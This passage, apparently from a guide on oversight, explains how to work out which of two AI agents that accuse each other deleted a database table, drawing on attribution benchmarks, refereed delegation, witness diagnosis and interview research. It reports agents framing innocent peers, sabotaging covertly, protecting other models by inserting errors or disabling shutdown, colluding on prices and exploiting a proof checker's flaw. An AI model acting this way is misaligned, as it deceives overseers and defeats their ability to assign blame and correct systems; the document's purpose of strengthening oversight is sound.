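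The newest results are similar. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) identified the responsible agent with up to 69.6% accuracy and the faulty step with up to 46.7%. The two figures come from different models, both given the correct answers to the tasks. The method starts from the final result and traces handoffs, names and numbers back through the log. It then gives the model the connected steps in detail and an outline of the rest.

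A stronger model does not solve the problem by itself. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log at once, it found the right agent in 65.8% of cases but the right step in only two of the 58 Magentic-One logs. With the selected steps, it found the right step in 19 of the 58.

Longer logs remain hard to diagnose even with good selection. Luo and colleagues also tested nine methods on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, this time without correct answers. The best method at finding the exact step where the failure began was right 23.6% of the time and off by 35 steps on average. The highest accuracy for identifying the responsible agent was 54.2%. An agent that has worked on a database for several hours can easily have taken more than 156 steps.

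Even a method with 70% accuracy would provide only weak evidence in a mutual accusation. If it named the guilty agent in 70% of disputes between two agents, whichever one was guilty, its answer would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. An overseer who always followed it would blame the honest agent in 30% of disputes. The benchmarks don't show how accurate a method would be with two suspects. Their teams are mostly larger, which makes guessing harder, but their agents had no reason to mislead someone reading the records.

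Better records help as much as better methods. The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the cases cannot be reliably resolved for that reason. They collected 220 failed runs with full traces, including each agent's instructions, incoming messages and context, and gave an investigating agent either the full traces or only the outputs. Full traces raised its accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent at fault and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step where the error occurred.

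In the example of the missing backup, a log of outputs shows the clean-up agent deleting the table. The agent's input shows that it had just received a message saying the backup was complete. An overseer who saved both agents' context windows after the accusation should therefore give them to whoever reads the log.

### Running it again with one step changed

The overseer can sometimes run the experiment that the definition of a decisive error describes. The overseer restores the database and both agents to the moment before the suspicious command, replaces that command with a harmless one, and lets the system continue. If the table survives with the harmless command but disappears with the original, the original command caused the loss.

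Many attribution methods have a model predict the result of this experiment instead of running it. Liao and colleagues ask a model whether repairing a step would have prevented the failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a corrected log and simulate how the run would have ended. These predictions may be good guesses, but they add no new evidence because the model has only the original records.

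Chen and colleagues re-ran their systems to test suspicious steps. An investigating agent picked out these steps from the full trace, then restarted the run from those points. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The gain may have been so small because the re-runs could only test steps that the investigator already suspected.

One obstacle is the randomness of language models, which also limits replay in PeerReview. A table may survive a single re-run by luck, so the overseer has to compare many runs with the change and many without it. If the table disappears in 18 of 20 unchanged runs and 3 of 20 changed ones, the command clearly mattered, but a difference between 12 and 9 could easily be chance.

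Setting the model to always pick the most likely word does not fully remove the randomness. A server that handles several requests at once may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and occasionally the output. Du and Chen got exact repeats by fixing the model's weights and all random seeds, and by doing one re-run at a time on an otherwise idle server. A company that rents its model from a provider usually cannot do this, so it has to rely on repeated runs and a margin of error.

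The surroundings also have to be restored, not only the database. A web page that the billing agent read may have changed since, and a queue of unpaid invoices may now be empty. The other agent was working at the same time, and the outcome may have depended on whose command reached the database first. Agents can also influence each other in ways that no record captures. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulations outside the recorded channel, their method failed to detect part of the responsibility, but it did not assign that part to another agent.

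A live re-run can also repeat actions that nobody can undo. If the billing agent sent invoices during the disputed hour, for example, it would send them again. The overseer can instead use a copy of the system, with a stand-in for the mail server that returns the recorded replies. This works while the agent repeats what it did before. Once the changed step leads it to send a different email, there is no recorded reply, and the stand-in has to make one up. The longer the re-run continues after that, the more its result depends on invented replies. Short re-runs are therefore safest, such as one covering the few steps between a command and the loss of the table. Even that may be impossible if nobody saved a copy of the table before the deletion.

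### Refereed delegation

When the dispute is only over the result of a computation, one way of re-running it is certain to expose the party in the wrong. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client with a weak computer who gives the same computation to several powerful servers and gets different answers. Its protocol lets the client identify the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. A later version, *Refereed delegation of computation*, uses its title as the name for such protocols.

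*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains how a referee can settle a dispute between two parties that ran the same program from the same state, meaning the same contents of memory. If their results differ, there must be a step that they entered with the same state and left with different ones. The referee finds that step by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, then re-runs only that step.

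If two parties run a program of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps and their states first differ at step 700,000, a referee can find that step by repeatedly halving the range. The referee first asks both parties for a hash of their state after step 524,288. The hashes match, so the dispute lies in the second half. If they had differed, it would lie in the first. The referee then does the same with the half that contains the dispute.

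| Halving | State compared | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after step 524,288 | same | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | after step 786,432 | different | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | after step 655,360 | same | 655,361 to 786,432 |
| 4 | after step 720,896 | different | 655,361 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | after step 699,999 | same | 700,000 |

After *k* halvings, 2²⁰⁻ᵏ steps are left, so 20 halvings leave one. The referee runs step 700,000 from the state that both parties accept and sees whose result is wrong. In total, it compares 20 pairs of hashes and runs one step instead of more than a million. A program twice as long would need only one more halving.

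Sending false hashes during the search doesn't help a dishonest party, because the stretch being searched always begins with a state the parties agree on and ends with one they disagree on. The search may find a later disagreement instead of the first, but it still ends at a single step that the honest party ran correctly and the dishonest party has to defend. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, narrows a disagreement in a similar way, with claims instead of program steps.

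The method depends on several conditions:

- The parties must agree on the program and the starting state.
- Each step must give the same result whoever runs it, because otherwise two honest parties could differ.
- The parties must commit themselves to their states in advance, by handing over hashes before they know which step the referee will check. A party could otherwise make up a new state to suit each question.
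- At least one party must be honest. If both lie, Arun and colleagues note, the referee will expose one of them and accept a wrong result from the other.

Machine learning did not meet the second condition until recently. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that forces every chip to use the same order. On one common chip, this made a Llama model with a billion parameters take around 60% longer to train or run.

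One procedure is for a client who pays two providers to train the same model and gets different results. Each provider hashes its model at regular checkpoints, and the referee looks for the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ. There are fewer than a hundred hashes at a time, so the referee compares them all instead of repeatedly halving the range. The providers then re-run the disputed stretch with more frequent checkpoints until only one training step is left. Within that step, the referee finds the first mathematical operation on which they differ and computes it. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

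*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea of two competing parties to evaluating models that the referee cannot look inside. It notes, however, that the existing protocols for refereed delegation don't seem to apply there directly.

They don't directly apply to the two agents with the customer table either, since the billing agent and the clean-up agent were not running the same computation. But they could settle parts of the dispute. Suppose each agent's developer kept a copy of the morning's backup and of the database's command log, and the developers now disagree about what the table contained at noon. A referee could use halving to find the first command after which their versions differ, then run that command on a copy. If a harness logged a reply that the provider says its model never gave, a referee could recompute the reply, provided someone had recorded the input, the model version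 and the random seed.

Re-running a command shows what it did but not who sent it. If the developers disagree about which login issued command 4,012, the result is the same under either name, so the referee has to check signed records. Signed records can also leave a dispute unresolved. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) considers an agent that rejects a message because the signature is invalid. An auditor who did not see the exchange cannot tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is making a false accusation. If messages always arrive unaltered, at least one of the two must be dishonest, so the proposed system blames the link between them. In a large group, a dishonest agent gradually stands out because its links with many partners keep failing. With only two agents, there is one link, and each failure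 counts equally against both.

### Logs shaped by a liar

The attribution benchmarks mostly contain honest mistakes. The agents in Who&When failed at ordinary questions, and nobody had given them a reason to hide it. *POIROT* (2026) has agents audit their own group and tests them on normal sessions with faults inserted by researchers, but an inserted fault is still different from a cover-up. The accuracy figures may not carry over to a log that one of the agents has tried to manipulate.

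A lying agent could leave incriminating plans out of its messages and put something suspicious in the other agent's path. This could fool many of the newer methods. For instance, a method that traces handoffs and repeated names back through the log might follow a false trail that the guilty agent laid.

Tests with malicious agents are rare. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) planted agents that sabotaged their group while appearing helpful, for example by steering a discussion towards a problem the user had not asked about. The study used questionnaires and monitored behaviour during the work, so its results do not show whether someone could have found the saboteurs by reading the log afterwards.

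Du and Chen study a situation closer to the overseer's. In their system, Audita, each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. They simulated incidents in factories and warehouses and let attackers tamper with the records. When the log had no signatures, attackers framed an innocent party in all 450 trials by forging entries. With signatures, the forged entries failed the signature check and the verdict did not change.

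Their more worrying attack doesn't require forging any records. Suppose the clean-up agent behaves well unless the billing agent reports an error, in which case it deletes the customer table and cites the report as its reason. Every entry in the log is genuine. If the overseer re-runs the incident without the report, the table survives, because the report really was a cause of the loss. The re-running test therefore implicates the billing agent, even though that agent was honest.

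Du and Chen ran two attacks of this type in 600 simulated incidents, and the innocent agent got the highest possible score for causal involvement every time. Audita never found it guilty, because a guilty verdict also requires evidence that the agent broke one of its own rules. Reporting an error doesn't break any, unlike deleting the table without permission.

The drawback of this protection is that it also clears an agent that follows all its rules and still makes a disastrous choice. The verdict also depends heavily on how the overseer has written the rules. Changing only the rules, while keeping the causal facts the same, changed the finding of guilt in 69.8% of cases. The attackers had no chance to defend themselves with a false story after the incident, so the tests provide little evidence of how persuasive such a story would be.

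Du and Chen also simulated accidents that no agent had caused. The language models judging these accidents named a culprit in every run, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". The experiments used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which are several generations old, and newer judges may be more likely to answer "NONE". An overseer can easily check this by giving the judge a few logs of accidents known to have had no culprit.

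## Using other agents as witnesses

If the records leave both agents under suspicion, the overseer can ask a third agent what it saw. Suppose a reporting agent uses the same customer database, reading the customer table several times an hour to draw up sales figures. It may be able to serve as a witness agent, one that saw some of the events and reports on them. Whether the overseer can use its account to decide between the two accused agents depends first on how many of the three might be lying.

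### How a third agent breaks the tie

Engineers studied accusations between machines in the 1960s, when they wanted large computers to find their own faulty parts. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966), Preparata, Metze and Chien described a system of units that test each other. They published this model, now called the PMC model after their initials, more widely in 1967. After each test, the tester reports the other unit as faulty or sound. Sound units always report correctly, but faulty units may report anything, including the truth. An outside party collects the results and tries to work out which units are faulty.

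For agents, "faulty" can mean that an agent's statements about the incident may be false. If the billing agent and the clean-up agent each report that the other is faulty, one or both of them are faulty, because the model assumes that a sound agent never accuses another sound agent. The model therefore doesn't cover disputes in which two honest agents suspect each other, and the overseer has to rule these out separately.

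Suppose the reporting agent reports that the clean-up agent is faulty and the billing agent is sound. If at most one of the three agents is faulty, this report settles the dispute. The mutual accusation shows that the billing agent or the clean-up agent is faulty, so the reporting agent must be sound and its report true.

If two of the three could be faulty, the same reports have several explanations:

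| Faulty agents | Do the reports fit? |
|---|---|
| Clean-up agent only | Yes. The other two tell the truth. |
| Billing agent only | No. A sound reporting agent would have called the billing agent faulty. |
| Reporting agent only | No. The other two would be sound and would not accuse each other. |
| Clean-up and reporting agents | Yes. The reporting agent's statements happen to be true. |
| Billing and reporting agents | Yes. Together they are framing the clean-up agent. |
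| Billing and clean-up agents | No. A sound reporting agent would have called both faulty. |

In general, a system needs at least 2*t* + 1 units to identify every faulty unit when up to *t* may be faulty. Preparata and colleagues prove this by splitting a smaller system into two halves. Each half reports that its own members are sound and the other half's are faulty. The reports would be the same whichever half was faulty, so nobody can tell which it is. Two agents that accuse each other are the smallest case of this, with one agent in each half.

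When 2*t* + 1 units all test each other and at most *t* are faulty, the outside party looks for a group of at least *t* + 1 units that all call each other sound. Such a group is either entirely sound or entirely faulty, since a sound member would have reported a faulty one. It is too large to be entirely faulty, so its members are sound and their reports identify the faulty units. For example, if two of five agents are lying, the three honest ones form such a group.

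Each unit also needs at least *t* others to test it. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that these two conditions are enough if no two units test each other. In a mutual accusation, two units do test each other, so both conditions can hold without showing which one is faulty. Suppose the billing agent vouches for the reporting agent, but the reporting agent saw nothing of either suspect's work. Each of the three agents has one other agent reporting on it, yet the overseer still can't tell which suspect to believe. A useful witness must have observed at least one of the two suspects.

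An overseer with many possible witnesses can save effort by looking for one faulty agent at a time, removing it and asking again. With 13 units, up to six of them faulty, identifying all the faulty units in one round takes at least 78 tests. Preparata and colleagues give an arrangement that finds at least one faulty unit with 23 tests.

Some groups of language models seem to do better than these limits allow. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven agents solving school mathematics problems still reached a sound consensus in most arrangements when six of them were malicious. But an agent can check a calculation for itself, and it cannot check in the same way whether another agent deleted a table an hour ago.

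### What a witness could have seen

*A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) describes the PMC model's tests as complete enough to determine whether a unit is faulty. A witness agent usually knows much less. It may have seen only that the customer table existed at 11:58 and was gone at 12:03. This does not identify the culprit, but it could decide the case if the harness logs show that one suspect was not running during those five minutes.

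If the reporting agent names the clean-up agent, the overseer should ask how it knows. It may have seen the deletion command in a shared terminal, or it may have read a message from the billing agent blaming the clean-up agent. In the second case, it is only repeating one party's accusation.

The model also assumes that a sound unit never makes mistakes, but an honest agent can misremember or misread what it saw. Duarte and colleagues mention later models in which sound units can err, and others that use probabilities. These fit the overseer's problem better but lack the certainty that made the original model attractive.

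Finally, the overseer has to choose *t*, the maximum number of agents that might be lying. The overseer can't learn this number from the reports, so assuming "at most one" requires a reason to believe that the witness has no stake in the dispute.

### Finding the liar among several sources

A language model acting as judge may not use the reports to expose a liar, even when they are enough to do so. Anthropic tested this in August 2026. A listening agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world. One lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

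One baseline ignored a scout's reports once two other scouts had contradicted it. It required two contradictions because, after only one, either scout could be the liar. With a single liar and no honest mistakes, this rule never excludes an honest scout, because only the liar can contradict an honest scout. Two liars, however, could get an honest scout excluded by both contradicting it.

Claude Mythos 5 remained about 85% accurate in choosing routes as the dishonest scout lied more often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models scored closer to an ideal listener that had identified the liar, and the models ranked in the same order across four scenarios. Anthropic concluded that all the models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but are not disposed to act on this without prompting.

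A judge deciding between agents that accuse each other already knows that someone may be lying, so it may do better than the listener, which had no such warning. But the scripted scout did not adapt its lies to what the others had reported. A guilty agent that knew what the reporting agent had seen could avoid contradicting it.

### When only one witness knows

Trusting the majority can also fail when nobody lies. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts all four agents shared favoured the worse option. Each agent also held facts the others lacked, and these made the other option the right choice. The agents discussed the decision and then voted.

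Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups had the evidence they needed, but agents kept decisive facts to themselves or failed to persuade the others.

The listener trusted a bad source too much, while the groups made the opposite mistake and gave too little weight to a good one. Anthropic points out that making a model more sceptical of everyone would help with the scouts but do harm in the groups.

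An overseer can avoid part of this conflict by asking witnesses for observations rather than opinions. Suppose nine agents had access to the database, and only the reporting agent saw the deletion command. The other eight might think the clean-up agent an unlikely culprit because it has always been careful. If all nine vote on who is guilty, those eight would outvote the only agent that knows. If each agent instead describes what it saw, only the reporting agent will have anything to say about the deletion, and the overseer can check its evidence. Single agents with all the facts scored nearly perfectly, so it may also be better to give the collected statements to one judge than to let the witnesses discuss them.

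### Why copies of one model are weak corroboration

Agreement among witnesses who saw something relevant is stronger evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose three witnesses each name the right culprit 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one witness.

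The difference is larger when the witnesses are unanimous. One such witness has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, the same as an attribution method with 70% accuracy. If three independent witnesses all name the clean-up agent, their ratios multiply to about 12.7, which raises the probability of its guilt from 50% to 93%. If they share all their errors, the ratio stays at 2.3 and the probability rises only to 70%. An overseer who mistook three identical witnesses for independent ones would estimate the risk of a wrongful verdict at 7% when it was 30%.

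Language models fall between these extremes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product labels, measured how strongly their errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors say nothing about another's, and 1 means that the models always err together. The average was 0.53 between members of the same model family and 0.34 between members of different families. If *n* witnesses have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

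*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. By this formula, three witnesses from the same family are worth about 1.5 independent witnesses, and three from different families about 1.8. The same formula shows why *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) valued a panel of nine model judges at about two.

Using different models as witnesses reduces shared errors, but the benefit varies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two models that differed only in their training random seed had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The overseer can't measure shared errors only by counting how often witnesses agree. Methods that estimate reliability without knowing the right answers usually assume independent errors, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that they fail when models share errors.

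All these correlations come from models that judged the same material. Witnesses to an incident may have seen different things, which can matter more than which model they run. Two copies of one model have separate sources of information if one watches the database and the other watches the mail gateway, whereas two different models that read the same false log entry may both repeat it.

Copies of a model can also invent the same detail. In a writing exercise at Anthropic, several agents, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they had received no guidance on what to write about. If two people separately mention the same odd detail, an investigator would usually conclude that it is true or that they have talked to each other. Two copies of a model may have each made it up, so the overseer should check the detail against the records even if the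 agents had no contact.

### Loyalty and collusion

A witness that knows the truth may also choose to hide it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models act to protect other models without being told to. All the models it evaluated did this in some way, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Some deliberately put errors in their answers, and some disabled a shutdown process. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) warns that when a company has one agent assess another, the assessor may not be accurate if it thinks a bad review could get the other agent shut down.

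According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), some critics think the result reflects the experiment's design more than cooperation between AIs. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, supports the main finding for five of the models. It also confirms that models resist a peer's shutdown more often if they have worked well with that peer before. However, the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an agent that might be shut down, which suggests that the behaviour is not a special loyalty among AIs.

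The models in these experiments were not asked to testify about a colleague's misconduct, so the results don't show how often such testimony would be false. But they are a reason for the overseer to ask which suspect a witness has worked with. If the reporting agent has relied on the clean-up agent for months, its testimony deserves less weight when it clears the clean-up agent than when it blames that agent. The overseer can also avoid telling witnesses that the guilty agent will be shut down.

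Agents can collude out of self-interest, too. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Witnesses who can't talk to each other can therefore still coordinate if they can read one another's statements in a shared log or forum, so the overseer should collect each statement where the other agents can't see it.

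### Letting every agent vote

*POIROT* tests how well a system's own agents can find the source of a failure, and how much they should talk to each other first. A separate model first lists everything that could have caused the failure, including agents, software, equipment and people. Each agent then reviews the session and reports what it did, what it noticed about the others, and who or what it suspects. In the full procedure, the agents read a summary of all the reports and question each other. They then vote in private, naming any number of culprits or none, and the procedure adds up the votes.

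The researchers compared this procedure with a single model that read the whole log. They used 121 of the failures from the Who&When dataset and inserted faults into two other systems. They built one of these systems, which imitates a clinic that plans walking therapy for children. The other is an existing system that uses twelve agents to imitate a trading firm. They also tested shorter versions of the procedure, in which the agents voted before reading each other's reports or before questioning each other. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the methods correctly attributed the following shares of failures.

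| System | Single model | Vote after own report only | Vote after reading all reports | Vote after questioning each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 30.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Clinic | 17.3% | 63.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Trading firm | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |

Across three models and three sets of failures, independent voting beat the single model in all nine comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The full procedure beat the single model in eight of the nine, but it cost two to six times as much as independent voting and was never significantly more accurate.

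The collapse at the trading firm came from a harmless oddity in one agent's data. The Fundamentals Analyst used a feed that contained financial results dated in the future, and most of the reports mentioned those dates. When agents voted alone, they usually named the real culprit. After reading the reports, many kept the culprit on their list but added the Fundamentals Analyst, which then received at least as many votes as the culprit. One agent, playing an optimistic researcher, found nothing wrong when it worked alone, but accused two agents, one of them innocent, after reading its colleagues' reports.

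Voting "none" was useful. When agents running the small model GPT-OSS 20B voted at the trading firm without first writing a report, they named an average of 7.6 of the 15 possible culprits. When they wrote one first, 55% named nobody, and the accuracy of the combined vote rose from 37% to 67%. An overseer should therefore make it easy for a witness to admit it doesn't know.

*POIROT* makes the overseer's task look easier than it is. The procedure was given the number of culprits in each case, which the overseer of a real dispute would not know. The agents also faced no punishment, so they had little reason to shift the blame. In the inserted fault that most resembled a lying agent, the trading firm's researcher pretended to do its job while undermining it. The full procedure caught the researcher in only 3 of 51 runs.

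Some witnesses also overlooked suspects outside their own group. In the clinic, the faults sometimes included a parent pressing for too many sessions. With the two GPT-OSS models, the full procedure correctly attributed only 5 of 100 such cases. Agents like these might lead an overseer to blame the billing agent or the clean-up agent when a person had deleted the table.

### Agents that report without being asked

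Witnesses sometimes come forward before anyone starts an inquiry. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could use a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted solutions. Their instructions forbade cheating. After almost an hour, when the group had solved 37 problems, an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs.

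*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an agent could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the statement trivially true, while its text stayed the same and passed the check. The trick spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

The researchers sorted the agents by how they behaved:

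| Behaviour | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Used the trick | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 objected. One of them, prover-beta, warned others privately, filed formal reports demanding disqualifications, and stopped working on proofs until the organisers restored fair conditions. Another, prover-rho, protested on the public board. Their reports did not stop the cheating. Clark writes that nobody watched the channel for complaints to the organisers during the run, and that the agents could not dispute a solution or remove it from the library.

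Many agents reported cheating without being asked, which is encouraging, but this was one run with one model. The objectors were also competing with the cheats for the same problems, so they stood to gain from a disqualification. At least one of them, prover-phi, suspected that the exercise was a test of its behaviour.

The cheating was also easy to prove, because the false solutions were in the library for everyone to read. Most of the group still noticed nothing, so an overseer should not take other agents' silence as a sign that a suspect is innocent. An agent that reports a deleted table may have no similar evidence to show.

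Early reports can be especially valuable in a mutual accusation. If the reporting agent complained about the clean-up agent's commands before the table disappeared, it can't have made up the complaint to support the billing agent's later story. The overseer needs a channel that somebody reads and a log that shows when each report arrived. But a report does not clear the agent that makes it. Prover-zeta and prover-iota, two of the agents that told DeepMind's organisers how to fix the flaw, had exploited it themselves.

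## Questioning the two agents separately

If the overseer is still unsure which agent deleted the customer table after checking records and witnesses, it can question the billing agent and the clean-up agent without letting either see the other's answers. Police do the same with human suspects, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how often interviewers spot the liar and which questions help.

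### Why a suspect's manner gives little away

People who judge by a speaker's behaviour tell truth from lies 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) cites this figure from a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) reports that professionals whose jobs require them to detect lies do no better than other people. If a judge is right 54% of the time whichever suspect is lying, the judge's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.54/0.46, or about 1.2. A judge's opinion that a suspect is lying would then raise the probability that the suspect is guilty from 50% to 54%.

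Manner helps so little because liars and truth-tellers try to make the same impression. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* (Vrij, Leal and Fisher, 2018) explains that both hide their nerves and look the interviewer in the eye. It cites a meta-analysis in which observers who could only see the speaker were right 52% of the time, and those who could only hear the speaker 63%. Even these small effects may be inflated. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes a simulation that assumes journals slightly favour positive results. Under that assumption, the published findings are what we would expect if people could not use such cues at all.

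The overseer has only the content of an agent's typed answers to go on, and human liars and truth-tellers do differ in what they say. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verbal Lie Detection* that liars try to keep the interviewer from learning facts that would expose the lie, while innocent suspects worry that the interviewer will not learn or believe what they know. Liars therefore avoid incriminating facts and keep their stories simple, while truth-tellers volunteer more. In one experiment, both groups carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewers never asked about the purpose, yet the liars still gave fewer details about what they had done.

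### Holding back the evidence

The best-supported way to exploit this difference is the Strategic Use of Evidence, or SUE. The interviewer needs a reliable fact about the suspect's actions, and the suspect must not know that the interviewer has it. In an example from Vrij and colleagues, a camera has recorded the suspect collecting a package from a deposit box at the central station. If the interviewer mentioned the recording first, a guilty suspect could invent a story that fits it.

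The interviewer therefore holds the recording back and first asks for a free account of the day. The interviewer then asks about facts the recording bears on, such as where the suspect went that evening and whether they passed through the station. A guilty suspect is likely to leave out or deny the visit, contradicting the evidence without knowing it, while an innocent traveller has no reason to hide it.

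The interviewer discloses the evidence only after that, moving from vague to exact. The interviewer might first say that the police have information about a recent visit to the station, and finish by naming the camera, the deposit box, the floor, the date and the time. As the disclosures become more exact, guilty suspects often change their story to fit, for example by admitting the visit but not the package, and each change contradicts something they said earlier.

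A meta-analysis of eight studies found that truth-tellers' statements fitted the evidence better than liars' did, with an effect size of *d* = 1.06. This means that the two groups' averages were 1.06 standard deviations apart. For a mutual accusation, it is more useful to know how often a liar's account would fit the evidence worse than a truth-teller's. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this probability is

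P = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score does alone. For *d* = 1.06, P is about 77%. So if exactly one of two suspects is lying, an overseer who blames the one whose account fits the evidence worse will blame the honest one about 23% of the time, assuming that the laboratory results carry over.

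A later meta-analysis of when interviewers disclose the evidence reported a larger effect, *g* = 1.72 (*g* is *d* corrected for small samples). Brennen and Magnussen are sceptical of most lie detection, but they consider SUE by far the most promising method that people can use. They note that the later meta-analysis contains only 16 studies and that innocent participants contradicted the evidence too. In their view, a contradiction is a reason to investigate further but does not by itself establish guilt.

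Vrij and colleagues add that most SUE research comes from the laboratories of two psychologists, Granhag and Hartwig. Granhag is also a co-author of their review. The experiments always give the interviewer suitable evidence, which may partly explain why SUE outperforms methods that don't use evidence.

### Three kinds of consistency

SUE compares a suspect's account with the record. An interviewer can also look for contradictions within a single account, or between accounts given on different occasions. Interrogators have long used all three checks. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) identifies them in a declassified 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, who asked connected follow-up questions, confronted suspects with outside facts, and made them repeat their stories.

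Contradictions between retellings are a poor guide, on their own, to who is lying. Liars who expect more questions memorise a story and repeat it, while truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time, so they forget some details, recall new ones and change others. As a result, liars can be as consistent as truth-tellers, and sometimes more so. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016), a review of 20 studies, reports that adults who agreed on a false story beforehand often matched each other's statements as closely as truthful groups did. Observers who relied on consistency to judge groups of adults were right only 52.5–70% of the time.

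Unanticipated questions make a memorised story less useful. Two people who falsely claim to have had lunch together have probably planned what to say they ate, but may not have planned where to say the door was in relation to their table. In one study that Vernham and colleagues review, interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed with each other as often as truthful pairs on expected questions, but less often on unexpected ones, such as those about the layout of a place. Answers to the unexpected questions could be used to classify 60–80% of truth-tellers and liars correctly. In another study, however, truthful groups were more consistent than lying groups on both kinds of question. Masip and colleagues also cite two studies in which unexpected questions did not make individual liars contradict themselves across interviews, but interviewers in those studies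 asked the same questions in three interviews in a row, so the questions were a surprise only the first time.

Masip and colleagues designed an interview that made it harder to repeat a story. Twenty-four people committed a mock crime, and another 24 did harmless tasks. Everyone then had to convince an interviewer that they had done the harmless tasks. The guilty participants could first ask an experimenter what those tasks were. The interviewer asked eight questions about central facts, such as what the first task was, and eight about peripheral ones, such as how many chairs were in the office. The participants had to answer quickly while the interviewer held a stopwatch. A week later, without warning, they had to answer the same questions again.

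Statistical software then classified the suspects by how consistent or evasive their answers were. Answers that gave no information, such as "I don't remember", counted as evasive. A combined measure treated a repeated answer as a sign of truth only if it wasn't evasive. In the follow-up study, 475 students and 142 police officers read transcripts from the same experiment and applied the same measures by hand.

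| Basis of the judgement | Software | Students | Police officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, all questions | 69% | 65% | 60% |
| Consistency, central questions only | 73% | 74% | 72% |
| Evasive answers | 87% | 87% | 85% |
| Consistency and evasive answers combined | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| Reader's own intuition | – | 76% | 77% |

The original interviewers were right only 54% of the time. Each had conducted only one of the two interviews, while the readers saw both sets of answers side by side. Even readers without instructions noticed contradictions that the interviewers could not have seen. An overseer should therefore let the judge compare the complete transcripts before deciding.

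The higher figures need some caution because they all come from the same 48 suspects, and the readers used cut-off scores that the researchers had calculated from those suspects' answers. The liars also had to describe an hour they had not lived through. A guilty clean-up agent would have a much easier task, because it really did spend the morning working on the database and could answer nearly every question truthfully, lying about only one command.

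### Details that can be checked

Liars know that detailed stories sound more believable, but also that an investigator may check the details, so many give details that nobody can check. An interviewer using the verifiability approach therefore looks for checkable details, such as activities with a named person, a phone call, a receipt or something a camera would have recorded.

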